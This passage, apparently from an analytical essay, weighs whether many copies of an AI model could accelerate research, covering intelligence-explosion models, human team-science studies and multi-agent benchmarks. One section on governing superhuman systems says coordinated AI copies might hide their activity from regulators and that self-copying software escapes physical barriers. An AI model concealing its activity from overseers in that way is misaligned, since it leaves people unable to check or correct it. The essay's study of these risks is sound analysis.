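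The experiment would have to separate two causes of diminishing returns. Agents may get in one another's way, or the remaining improvements may be harder to find because somebody has already found the easy ones. Comparing populations that start from the same point and have the same time comes closer to isolating the first cause. Experimenters could also vary the coordination tools to see whether better tools change the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. That would show how fast parallelization technology can improve, and so which of the three cases is nearest the truth.

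Trammell's longer paper suggests a second test, based on the contest's history. Some past improvements may have been independent, so different people could have found them at the same time, while others may have made sense only after an earlier one. The more improvements depended on earlier ones, the less time a crowd of agents could have saved.

In April METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the contest's records by how deep each idea was and where it came from. It classed changing one setting from 30 to 15 as shallow, and Muon, a new training method, as originating in the speedrun. But knowing where an idea came from doesn't show whether another idea had to come first. In July METR (2026) estimated very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. Experimenters can compare this figure with the cost of agents, but can't tell from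 it how many people could have looked for improvements at once.

### Models in which more researchers keep helping

Most models of an intelligence explosion have no such ceiling. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the reasoning with a toy example. The number of computers is fixed, and one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, but there are now two researchers to write them.

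If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each requires only one and a half times as many (2, then 3, then 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. They keep getting faster, and mathematically the number of doublings becomes infinite after eight months. Physical limits would prevent that, but AI might improve enormously before it reached them.

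Eth and Davidson express this as *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. They estimate from past progress that *r* is about 1 to 4, then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 because computing power would no longer be growing.

The toy example assumes that two researchers always write twice as many papers as one. Suppose instead that doubling the researchers raises their output by only 41%, as it would if output grew with the square root of their number. In the explosive version, the second doubling needs 3 papers, and two researchers now write 1.41 a month, so it takes 2.1 months instead of 1.5. Each doubling now takes longer than the last, so growth fizzles even though ideas are no harder to find. Real estimates of *r* are less affected by this problem, because historical data already reflect whatever duplication occurred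 among human researchers. But they would mislead if crowding became worse in groups far larger than those the data cover.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, use a more general equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *β* measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves, and *λ* measures how strongly progress responds to more labour. Chan and colleagues assume that *E* grows in proportion to *A* once AI does all the research. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), so it rises as software improves if *λ* is greater than *β*. This is the same condition as *r* > 1, since *r* = *λ*/*β*.

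Their average figures are 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. At these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, AI will be advancing ten times as fast as it does today in about a year and a half.

The evidence behind these figures is thin, as Chan and colleagues say. They come from three subfields of AI research, and in two of them the 90% range for *r* extends well below 1. Researcher numbers and computing power grew together over the period, so better hardware may have made possible some of the progress attributed to researchers.

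With *λ* at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6 if software quality stays the same, and having a thousand times as many multiplies it by about 16,000. Such large numbers are plausible in this debate, since the paper estimates that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's. But nobody has observed a research field grow a thousandfold in a few years. Chan and colleagues, citing Trammell's longer paper, accept that such models may fail for extremely large amounts of labour because some problems must be solved in sequence.

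Chan and colleagues note, however, that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, smarter AI systems would contribute more than the model allows. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency from gains in capability, and finds a limit to what capability can do alone. In its model, efficiency gains act as population growth for AI researchers, because the same computers can run more of them. Better capabilities raise the ceiling on what research can achieve but add no labour, and a fixed population of AI researchers can't sustain exponential growth.

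### How quickly the returns diminish

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam disputed the assumption about numbers in October 2026. He accepts that a large population of agents can solve many problems faster, but doubts that it can solve much harder problems than a small one. He thinks a runaway loop would need repeated conceptual breakthroughs.

He arranges possible returns on a scale. At the top, doubling the input more than doubles the output, as in the estimate by Chan and colleagues. Independent jobs can give linear returns, where doubling the input doubles the output. Below that, output grows as the input raised to a power smaller than 1, and the size of that power makes an enormous difference.

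| Exponent | Input needed to double output | Output from 1,000 times the input |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.6 times | about 16,000 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 32 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 2 times |

Logarithmic returns are worse still, since each tenfold increase in agents adds only the same fixed amount. Naam argues that such returns cannot sustain a runaway loop if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last. He reads the clearest results from larger agent teams as logarithmic or worse. In OpenAI's own records, AI use grew far faster than the number of experiments.

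His comparison is useful but imperfect. A score on a set of test problems can't rise above 100%, so it has to flatten eventually, whereas the rate of progress in a research field has no such maximum. A field also contains many problems that different agents can work on separately, so its exponent could be much higher than the exponent for a single hard problem. Solving a thousand ordinary problems at once might matter as much to whether human groups could keep up as solving one extraordinary problem.

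In September, Naam calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI systems could keep accelerating AI progress without any growth in human labour, training computers or other outside inputs. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper concludes that productivity gains have not reached that threshold, but that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore agree with Naam that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, and differ mainly about how soon that could change.

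The loop may also extend beyond software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one research sector help the others and higher output pays for more research. Both effects can offset diminishing returns, so explosive growth could still happen even if the software loop is too weak to cause it alone. But explosive growth that depended on building hardware and earning money would probably be slower and easier for outsiders to see.

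### Experiments that take their own time

Faster thinking would not shorten a five-year medical trial, just as it would not have sped up the SARS experiments on monkeys. A system with enough money and volunteers could test ten drugs at once and finish in five years, rather than the fifty it would take to test them one after another. But if the design of the second trial depends on the result of the first, the two will take ten years, however many copies of the system are running.

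AI research is less exposed to this problem, but training runs for the leading models can still take three months or more. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of any efficiency gain to shorten them. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut the run to a third of its length and still train a system with ten times as much effective computing. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Developers can also keep improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention similar remedies but say it is unclear how far they can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much such delays would matter.

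Other sciences have fewer remedies. A good simulation can replace some experiments, as it would in Trammell's robot factory, but somebody first has to compare it with the real thing, which takes time, especially where the process is slow or poorly understood. In medicine, the simulation would have to predict what happens inside patients over five years, and checking this takes at least one five-year trial, unless old records are good enough.

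### Copies that make the same mistakes

Large groups are often more reliable than their members because individual errors cancel out. Suppose eleven advisers each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. But if all eleven make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single adviser.

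Copies of one AI model are somewhere between these extremes. For estimates of a quantity there is a simple formula. If *N* copies are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as good as the average of

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent advisers, and a million copies are worth hardly more. As with Amdahl's law, additional copies soon stop helping. A developer would have to reduce the correlation instead.

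A group whose members think alike also explores fewer ideas. Trammell says that copies of today's AI systems are much less diverse than a human team of the same size, and he considers this a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Diversity is central to Singer and Garzino Demo's case. They expect deep breakthroughs to come from varied groups of AI agents rather than one superintelligent agent, based partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page. The result shows that, on sufficiently difficult problems, a group with different methods can be expected to do better than a group of the best individual performers. The best performers tend to get stuck in the same places, while a varied group usually has a member who can continue from where another stopped. Diverse groups can also leave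 careful checking to some members and risky speculation to others, since one researcher seldom does both well.

The network scientist Petter Holme, in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, is wary of the general analogy. Human societies show collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and nobody knows which would prevail among AI agents. Singer and Garzino Demo partly answer this concern by tracing the benefits of diversity to the structure of hard problems rather than to anything specifically human. However, Hong and Page's result assumes that a group can recognise a better solution when a member finds it, and in the ulcer controversy most of the field failed to do that for decades.

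Trammell replies that developers could solve the diversity problem. Neural networks are far easier to alter than brains, so additional training and learning on the job should eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. This seems plausible, but the copies would lose some of their other advantages. Copies that have learned to think differently may misunderstand one another more often, and developers could no longer safely average their weights. Giving identical copies different instructions avoids these problems, but may leave their shared blind spots in place.

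### Which limits bind people more

Coordination costs limit people much more than machines. People also sometimes leave to found a competitor, which Trammell presumes AI models won't be tempted to do. Correlated errors currently limit machines more, since a human team gets much of its diversity from its members' different educations and careers, without having to plan for it. Work that has to be done in order limits both, though fast AI copies finish the thinking involved sooner.

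The 10,000-hour job illustrates how these differences combine. A human group in which each member adds an hour of coordination is fastest with about a hundred members, who finish in 695 hours. If each AI copy adds only a minute, a thousand copies working at human speed finish in about 526 hours. That is only 1.3 times faster, because the chain of steps still takes 500 hours. If the copies also think ten times faster and the whole chain consists of thinking, they finish in about 68 hours, roughly a tenth of the human group's time. If 300 hours of the chain are spent waiting for an experiment, the same copies need about 338 hours, roughly half the human group's time.

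## Studies of human research groups

The hour of coordination per member in that example was illustrative. Social scientists use publications, patents and reports to funders to study how real research groups form and how well they work. Most of the evidence is correlational. It can show that projects with more universities tend to do worse, but not that adding a university to a particular project would harm it. The main exceptions are laboratory experiments in which small groups and individuals attempt the same short tasks.

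### Reaching the frontier

The economist Benjamin Jones argues that researchers carry a growing "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, each generation has to study for longer to reach the frontier of a field or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists need partners. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and he was probably the only person in the world who did.

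Jones (2008) tested the argument in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, using records of 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely per decade to change fields between one patent and the next. Among people who first patented something between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at that first patent rose by about eight months per decade. Jones could find birth dates for only about 56,000 inventors, who were not a random sample. But in another abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011), Jones reports that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors produced their noted work also rose, by six years over the twentieth century.

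Jones found, surprisingly, that in 31 of 36 technical categories, inventors in his sample obtained their first patent at about 29, regardless of how much earlier knowledge the field required. But team sizes varied widely, from 1.41 inventors per patent for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. He argues that people won't enter a field that demands much longer study unless it also pays more. In his account, they study for about as long in every field, and in the difficult ones they learn a smaller part of what is known and work with others.

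Of the limits on human research groups, the need to divide expertise among people is the one that copying an AI model would remove most completely, because one model could learn what Hoff, Mazor and Faggin each knew. The patents Jones studied don't show how much this would speed up research. Teams may also have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper communication, and specialists working together do more than fill gaps in each other's education.

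### Whether large teams have fewer new ideas

Scientific teams have grown too. *Why and Wherefore of Increased Scientific Collaboration*, by Freeman, Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff, draws on earlier research, including a 2007 study by Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, to report that papers with more authors attract more citations and appear more often in prominent journals. But citation counts don't show whether a paper starts a new line of research or completes an old one.

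The disruption index is an attempt to measure this difference. It compares a paper with its references, meaning the earlier works it cites:

D = (*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B* + *R*)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that later researchers use the paper and ignore the work it cites, while a score near −1 means that they nearly always cite the two together.

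In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) applied the disruption index to more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. As teams grew from one member to fifty, measured disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. About two thirds of the effect remained when they compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject matter. Large teams built more on recent, popular work, and small teams on older, less popular work. Unusual combinations of distant fields became more common as teams grew to eight to ten members, then less common. Wu and colleagues infer that such combinations get published more easily when a few people know both fields than when the knowledge is spread across a large team. If that is right, a model that has learned many fields would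 have an advantage over a committee of specialists.

*Nature* published a version of the study in 2019, and the main finding has been in dispute ever since. One objection is that larger teams cite more works, and the more works a paper cites, the more likely a later paper is to cite one of them too. This lowers the paper's score even if it is no less original. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), by Alexander Petersen and colleagues, allows for reference lists and for the growth of citations over time. Disruption then rises slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations between two authors and 25, which the paper describes as the level of noise.

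Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen's group had counted citations for only five years, whereas small teams' best work often takes a decade to attract attention. Using the same statistical model but counting citations over ten years or more, they again found that team size had a negative effect. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran the analysis under a set of equally defensible choices. They also found that larger teams scored lower, but the difference was so small that they question whether it matters in practice.

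The latest study, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. Huang and Xie randomly removed references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years, thirty years or without limit, so a short citation period can't explain the result. They also designed a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. The average score on this index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index also separates prize-winning papers and other recognised breakthroughs from ordinary papers far better than the old one does.

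However, the new index may partly reflect fame. Suppose two papers share a reference that 500 other papers cite. One of the two has 1,000 citations and the other has 10, and a fifth of the papers citing each one also cite the reference. The first scores (800 − 200)/(800 + 200 + 300) = 0.46 and the second scores (8 − 2)/(8 + 2 + 498) = 0.01, although later researchers ignore the reference equally often. Breakthroughs and papers by larger teams both attract many citations.

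Researchers therefore still disagree about whether the effect is positive or negative, and two of the critical studies find it very small. Neither side's results give good reason to predict that a huge collective of AI copies would be unoriginal because of its size. They also don't show that size would help, since most of the comparisons are of teams of about ten people or fewer.

### Work across institutions

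An AI system working across many laboratories would have to coordinate work between institutions, which human researchers find difficult. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler's 2005 study, whose abstract appears in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, covered 62 collaborations from 1998 and 1999 funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects whose leaders came from many disciplines reported as many good outcomes as those with leaders from fewer disciplines. However, projects whose leaders came from many universities were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes.

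One argument for copies is that they would share concepts, which Sotala expects to help digital minds cooperate well. People from different disciplines often lack shared concepts, yet in these projects working across disciplines caused less trouble than working across universities. A later study by Cummings and Kiesler did find that differences of discipline weakened working ties between individual researchers, but shared concepts may still solve a smaller part of the coordination problem than Sotala's argument suggests.

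Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 projects to examine more closely why collaborations across universities can go wrong. Projects did better at producing knowledge, creating tools and training students if their members coordinated more, above all by dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge to one another. Projects with more universities coordinated less, though they presumably needed to coordinate more. In the statistical analysis, insufficient coordination explained these projects' poorer results. The study can't rule out the reverse, that people stop coordinating when a project is already failing.

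A presentation by Cummings (2010) cites earlier findings that people at separate sites talk informally less often, have less common ground, know less about what the others are doing, and face more delays, misunderstandings and distractions at home. It also lists differences between institutions, including their promotion rules, teaching timetables, ethics procedures and patent agreements. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) notes that institutions differ in how they interpret rules on human subjects and ownership of intellectual property, and that countries differ in how they regulate scientific specimens.

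Faster communication would help with the missing information but wouldn't change those rules. If copies of one model worked in two hospitals, they could exchange findings in seconds, but both hospitals would still have to approve a joint study of their patients.

The practices that helped human groups helped only a little, or only with certain problems. In the 2005 study, bringing distant researchers together in person slightly reduced the harm from having many universities. In 2008, Cummings and Kiesler examined 3,911 pairs of collaborators and found that those who had already worked on a project together had stronger ties and suffered less from distance. *Collaboration structure, communication media, and problems in scientific work teams* (2007) found fewer coordination problems among teams that used email, but no significant benefit from telephone calls or, unlike the 2005 study, from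 meetings in person. Teams that used email did not have fewer problems of culture and security, which were more common in large or dispersed teams and where there was scientific competition or commercial interest. Easier communication gives a laboratory that fears losing a patent little reason to be more open.

A later and much larger study of remote teams, *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022), used 20 million papers and 4 million patents to compare teams in one city with teams spread over several. The proportion of papers with a disruption score above zero was 28% for teams in one place and 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. Adjusting for field, period, team size and the individual researchers narrowed the gap to 20.4% against 19.5%. This remaining difference depends on the disruption score, which is disputed.

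Their evidence about how team members divide the work doesn't depend on it. They collected authors' statements of their contributions to 89,575 papers in four journals. The same scientists helped to conceive the research in 63% of cases when they worked with people in their own city, but in only 51% when they worked remotely. They helped to perform experiments about equally often, in 42% and 43% of cases. The least and most cited members of a team were also much less likely to develop ideas together if they worked apart.

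Lin, Frey and Wu think this happens because early ideas are hard to put into words, and so hard to develop at a distance. Alternatively, people who already have a finished idea may look for a distant partner with the right equipment, in which case distance isn't the cause. If Lin, Frey and Wu are right, copies of an AI system could avoid much of the problem, because one copy can send another the full record of its half-formed thinking. A copy couldn't send a technician's feel for a temperamental instrument, which the technician may never have put into words.

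The Human Genome Project shows how well many sites can work together when the job suits them. Twenty centres in six countries took part in the sequencing, which finished in 2003. They could work at the same time because a genome divides into chromosomes and smaller regions, and each centre could sequence its own regions without waiting for the others. They also shared an accuracy standard of no more than one error in 10,000 letters. In 1996 they agreed to release new stretches of sequence quickly, preferably within 24 hours, so nobody had to wait for journal publication.

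The Human Genome Project succeeded at a kind of work that scores low on the disruption index. Lin, Frey and Wu report a score of −0.017 for the 2001 paper on the human genome, in the bottom 6%, and 0.96 for Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA. The low score suggests that twenty centres had a clear way to divide the work because earlier researchers had already settled the question, not that the project was less valuable. Copies of an AI system would probably be very good at projects like this one, but it is much less certain that they could organise the search for a question in the same way.

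### Groups against individuals

Experiments offer a more direct comparison, though on much smaller problems. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reviews seven studies, in most of which groups outperformed individuals. In a 1932 experiment by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning puzzles much more often than people working alone. Most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. This kind of checking fails when all the members make the same mistake, which identical copies of an AI system are prone to do.

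Adding people helped with some tasks but not others. When Gordon averaged people's estimates of an object's weight in 1924, the average became more accurate as the group grew. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups of four did no better than pairs at a version of the game twenty questions. This may be because people can estimate a weight separately and at the same time, whereas each question in the game depends on the last answer. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them.

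Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave groups a range of tasks, from visual puzzles to negotiation, and found that those that did well on one tended to do well on others. Success had more to do with how well the members coordinated than with their average intelligence or that of the cleverest member. If this held for AI systems, copying the best available model a thousand times would not be enough to make a good research group. However, the study tested small groups of people on short tasks, and the review gives no effect sizes.

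### Governing something more capable than oneself

Organisations routinely do what no individual could, and people still try to control them. AI Impacts suggests that this history could help in thinking about superhuman AI, but it refers only to "attempted control" and doesn't say how well the attempts work. Courts, auditors and regulators correct or close some companies, while others cause harm for years before anybody stops them. A drug regulator, like a safety inspector at a chemical plant, can stop a company without having its skills. The company has to show good trial results before it may sell a new medicine, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that the medicine is harmful.

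AI Impacts also gives two reasons for caution. Physical barriers can restrict people's movement but are less reliable against software that can copy itself. Designers may also give an AI system a very different structure from any that a group of people could have.

In a comment on the page, a reader makes the more fundamental objection that companies are not superintelligent, because outsiders can often see their mistakes. When a company dismisses a bad chief executive, for example, its share price may rise at once because many investors had recognised the problem long before. An ordinary person watching a modern chess program can't find its errors like this, and should assume that any move that looks odd has a reason they have missed. Someone replying to the comment accepts that companies are no guide to how dangerous a superintelligence could be, but maintains that people can still learn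 from past attempts to constrain powerful institutions in advance.

The reply seems right, but the precedent depends on conditions that might not hold with AI. Regulators are organisations too, and they work at about the same speed as the companies they regulate. They also learn a great deal from employees who complain, resign or testify. Copies of an AI system that shared one purpose might never do any of this, and regulators would then need another way to find out what was happening inside the organisation.

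### Which costs would remain

The human studies describe many costs, and AI copies would escape only some of them.

| Cost to human groups | Could copies of an AI system avoid it? |
|---|---|
| Training each newcomer for years | Largely, since copying a trained model takes little time |
| Forgetting, and losing people who leave | Partly, if the copies save what they learn and can find it again |
| Slow communication between sites | Largely among themselves, but not with the people in the laboratories |
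| Rivalry over credit and promotion | Probably within one developer's fleet, but not between rival owners |
| Ethics approval and agreements on ownership | No, as long as institutions keep those rules |
| Dividing the problem into useful parts | No, though they might do it faster |
| Waiting for experimental results | No, except where a simulation can replace the experiment |
| Judging which result is right | No, and shared blind spots could make it harder |

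Cummings and Kiesler found in 2007 that passing knowledge to one another and dividing responsibility for tasks were the most important activities. Copies of an AI system should be best at passing on knowledge. Dividing responsibility requires somebody to understand the problem well enough to see where it can be split, which identical weights and fast messages don't guarantee.

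## Controlled experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can already test how well copies of an AI model divide a problem. In the basic experiment, they give one agent and a group of agents the same task, tools and total amount of computation, and compare the results. Any difference should come from the way the agents work together. Without a limit on computation, five agents could do five times as much work as one, and might succeed for that reason alone. Researchers usually set the limit in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes.

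### One agent against a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran this experiment at Google and MIT with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system simply joins their answers together.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent divides the work among the others and checks what they send back.
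- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the others can also message one another.

Kim and Liu (2026) summarised the first version of the study in a post also called *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. That version covered 180 combinations of model, team and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The revised version adds two benchmarks and covers 260 combinations.

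| Benchmark | Type of work | One agent's score | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work at a command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
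| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all the tests, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents on average, but the results varied enormously. Financial analysis suited teams because its parts hardly depend on one another. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. The lead agent then combined what they found. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and never got very far with any of them.

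PlanCraft is the opposite case. A single agent made a diorite wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third did any necessary work.

The 70% loss occurred when researchers forced agents to split a task that has to be done in order. A lead agent with better judgement could have given the whole job to one agent and lost almost nothing. A large collective of AI copies need not use all its members on every job, so the relevant question is whether it could recognise tasks that are better given to one agent.

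### What splitting the context costs

An agent working alone can refer at any time to its whole context, which includes its instructions, what it has read and its own earlier steps. In a team, each agent has only part of this information and learns the rest from short messages, so the sender has to guess what the others will need. The agents' understanding of the situation also diverges as they continue to act.

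Messages use up computation as well. Single agents took an average of 7.2 turns of reasoning per task, centralised teams took 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. If the total number of tokens stays the same, each turn in a centralised team gets only about a quarter as many as a single agent's turn. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns *T* for a team of *n* agents:

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

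For ten agents this gives about 157 turns, which is an extrapolation because the main experiment had teams of at most four. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer than seven. The curve is weak evidence of what a thousand agents would do with a good method of organisation and no fixed budget.

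The study's most quoted figures are probably that errors are amplified 17.2 times in independent teams, which have no checking, and 4.4 times in centralised teams, where a lead agent checks. These figures estimate how much extra computation coordination failures caused, rather than how many more answers were wrong. Independent teams failed at 63.0% of tasks and single agents at 53.4%, so the teams failed only 1.18 times as often. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. But checking did help with particular mistakes. Single agents lost track of previously established facts in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and centralised teams in 8.3%.

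Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Coordination overhead stays the same, but there are fewer failures left to prevent. The table contains exceptions on both sides of the threshold, since some teams improved slightly on Workbench and centralised teams did badly on Terminal-Bench. The statistical term behind the threshold was also no longer significant when Kim and colleagues allowed for having only six benchmarks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. The threshold gave the right prediction in 15 of the 16 cases checked (94%).

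The full statistical model has an R-squared of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in scores that were not used to fit it. A much simpler version, which uses only the AI model's general capability and the numbers of tools and agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full model identifies the best type of team in 87% of new cases, but only on benchmarks that were used to fit it.

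Kim and colleagues say that they gave all systems the same total number of tokens, and single agents and centralised teams succeeded about equally often. Yet they also report that the teams had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the single agents. These results seem incompatible, so the comparison may not have been as equal as intended.

### When each agent has part of the information

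An AI system working across many laboratories might start with its information divided among them. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, tested this situation with 30 computing tasks and groups of 2 to 100 agents. Each agent received an equal share of the data and could send any messages to the others. The easiest tasks needed only a summary from each agent, such as the largest number in its share. Harder tasks, such as computing running totals, linked each agent's work to its neighbours'. The hardest, such as sorting one long list, could require every agent to hear from every other.

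Liu and colleagues compare *SR*(*k*), the success rate of *k* agents, with *SR*(1), the success rate of a single agent that has all the data:

coordination cost = 1 − *SR*(*k*)/*SR*(1)

With GPT-OSS-120B, a single agent succeeded at 96.7% of the easiest tasks, while two agents with half the data each succeeded at 82.0%. Coordination therefore reduced the success rate by a relative 15.2% (1 − 82.0/96.7). On the hardest tasks, the reduction with two agents was 48.8%. With fifty agents, it was 80% on the middle level and 100% on the hardest.

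These percentages need context because the amount of data grew with the group. A single agent given all the data for a fifty-agent group solved only 26.7% of the hardest tasks. Liu and colleagues also required every agent to give the complete answer, whereas a research group usually needs only one correct report. Their strongest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, still succeeded 40.6% of the time on the easiest tasks with a hundred agents.

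Records of the agents' messages show that they often found a sensible way to organise themselves without being told how. When they had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent. But they frequently answered too soon. In a group of a hundred, one agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 others. In another run, the agents gave twelve different answers to the same question, and some agents that had all the data they needed made mistakes in the final calculation. On the hardest tasks, groups did worse with a leader because the leader received more data than it could handle, like an overloaded hub in a large organisation.

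Faster messages would not have prevented most of these failures, because the agents needed to recognise when they had enough information and then combine it correctly. A developer who owned all the copies could avoid the problem by giving all the data to one copy, if it fitted. The results apply more directly when the data is too large for one copy, or when its owners won't put it in one place, as with the drug companies' data in MELLODDY.

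### More agents and better organisation

The software engineer Frederick Brooks observed that more programmers can make a project less productive. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for the same effect in groups of 1 to 32 agents that built web applications. The number of tokens per agent fell as the group grew to about eight agents, then rose in larger groups.

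In the experiment, total token use rose with every increase in group size. The total can rise even when each agent uses fewer tokens. If, for example, one agent uses 10,000 tokens on a project and each of eight uses 6,000, use per agent falls by 40%, but the project's total rises to 48,000. Wu, Liang and Hu didn't measure whether larger groups built better applications or finished sooner, so the result shows when agents start to use more tokens each, but not when they stop being useful or whether eight is the best size for a team.

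They also designed a structured team, in which a coordinator assigns specialised roles and agents contact one another directly only when their work requires it. On five projects, the team completed an average of 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an earlier multi-agent system, but used about four times as many tokens. In a comparison with Claude Code, which represented a single coding agent, the team completed 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%. Both used about the same number of tokens, but the team took a third longer. Five projects are too few to conclude much from the 3.7-point difference.

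CooperBench is a set of more than 650 programming tasks, each with two features for two agents to add to the same code. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the best coding agents lost nearly half their ability when they worked in pairs, and sending each other messages barely helped. In one exchange, an agent warned its partner that the partner's change would conflict with its own work. The partner acknowledged the warning and made the change anyway.

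In a later CooperBench (2026) run, a single agent passed 56% of the tasks, an ordinary pair passed 51%, and a team with a lead agent, a shared task list and shared notes passed 61%. The team was slower than the single agent, with a median time of 4 minutes 23 seconds against 3 minutes 50 seconds, while the ordinary pair was slightly faster than the single agent.

Starting more agents doesn't guarantee a faster result either. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested models as leaders of large groups. Kimi K2.5 ran the most agents at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The savings depended on whether the leader avoided repeated work and unnecessary waiting.

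*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that having three agents work in parallel on machine-learning projects improved the best solution the group produced, but not the one the agents chose to submit. The agents often failed to recognise their best solution, so Hong and Page's result about diverse groups would not apply here.

### When a team can use more computation

Equal budgets help isolate the effect of organisation, but a developer with plenty of chips may care more about quality or speed. Anthropic's research system, introduced in 2025, uses a lead agent and several subagents to investigate a question. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that the system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test. It used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat.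 Working in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

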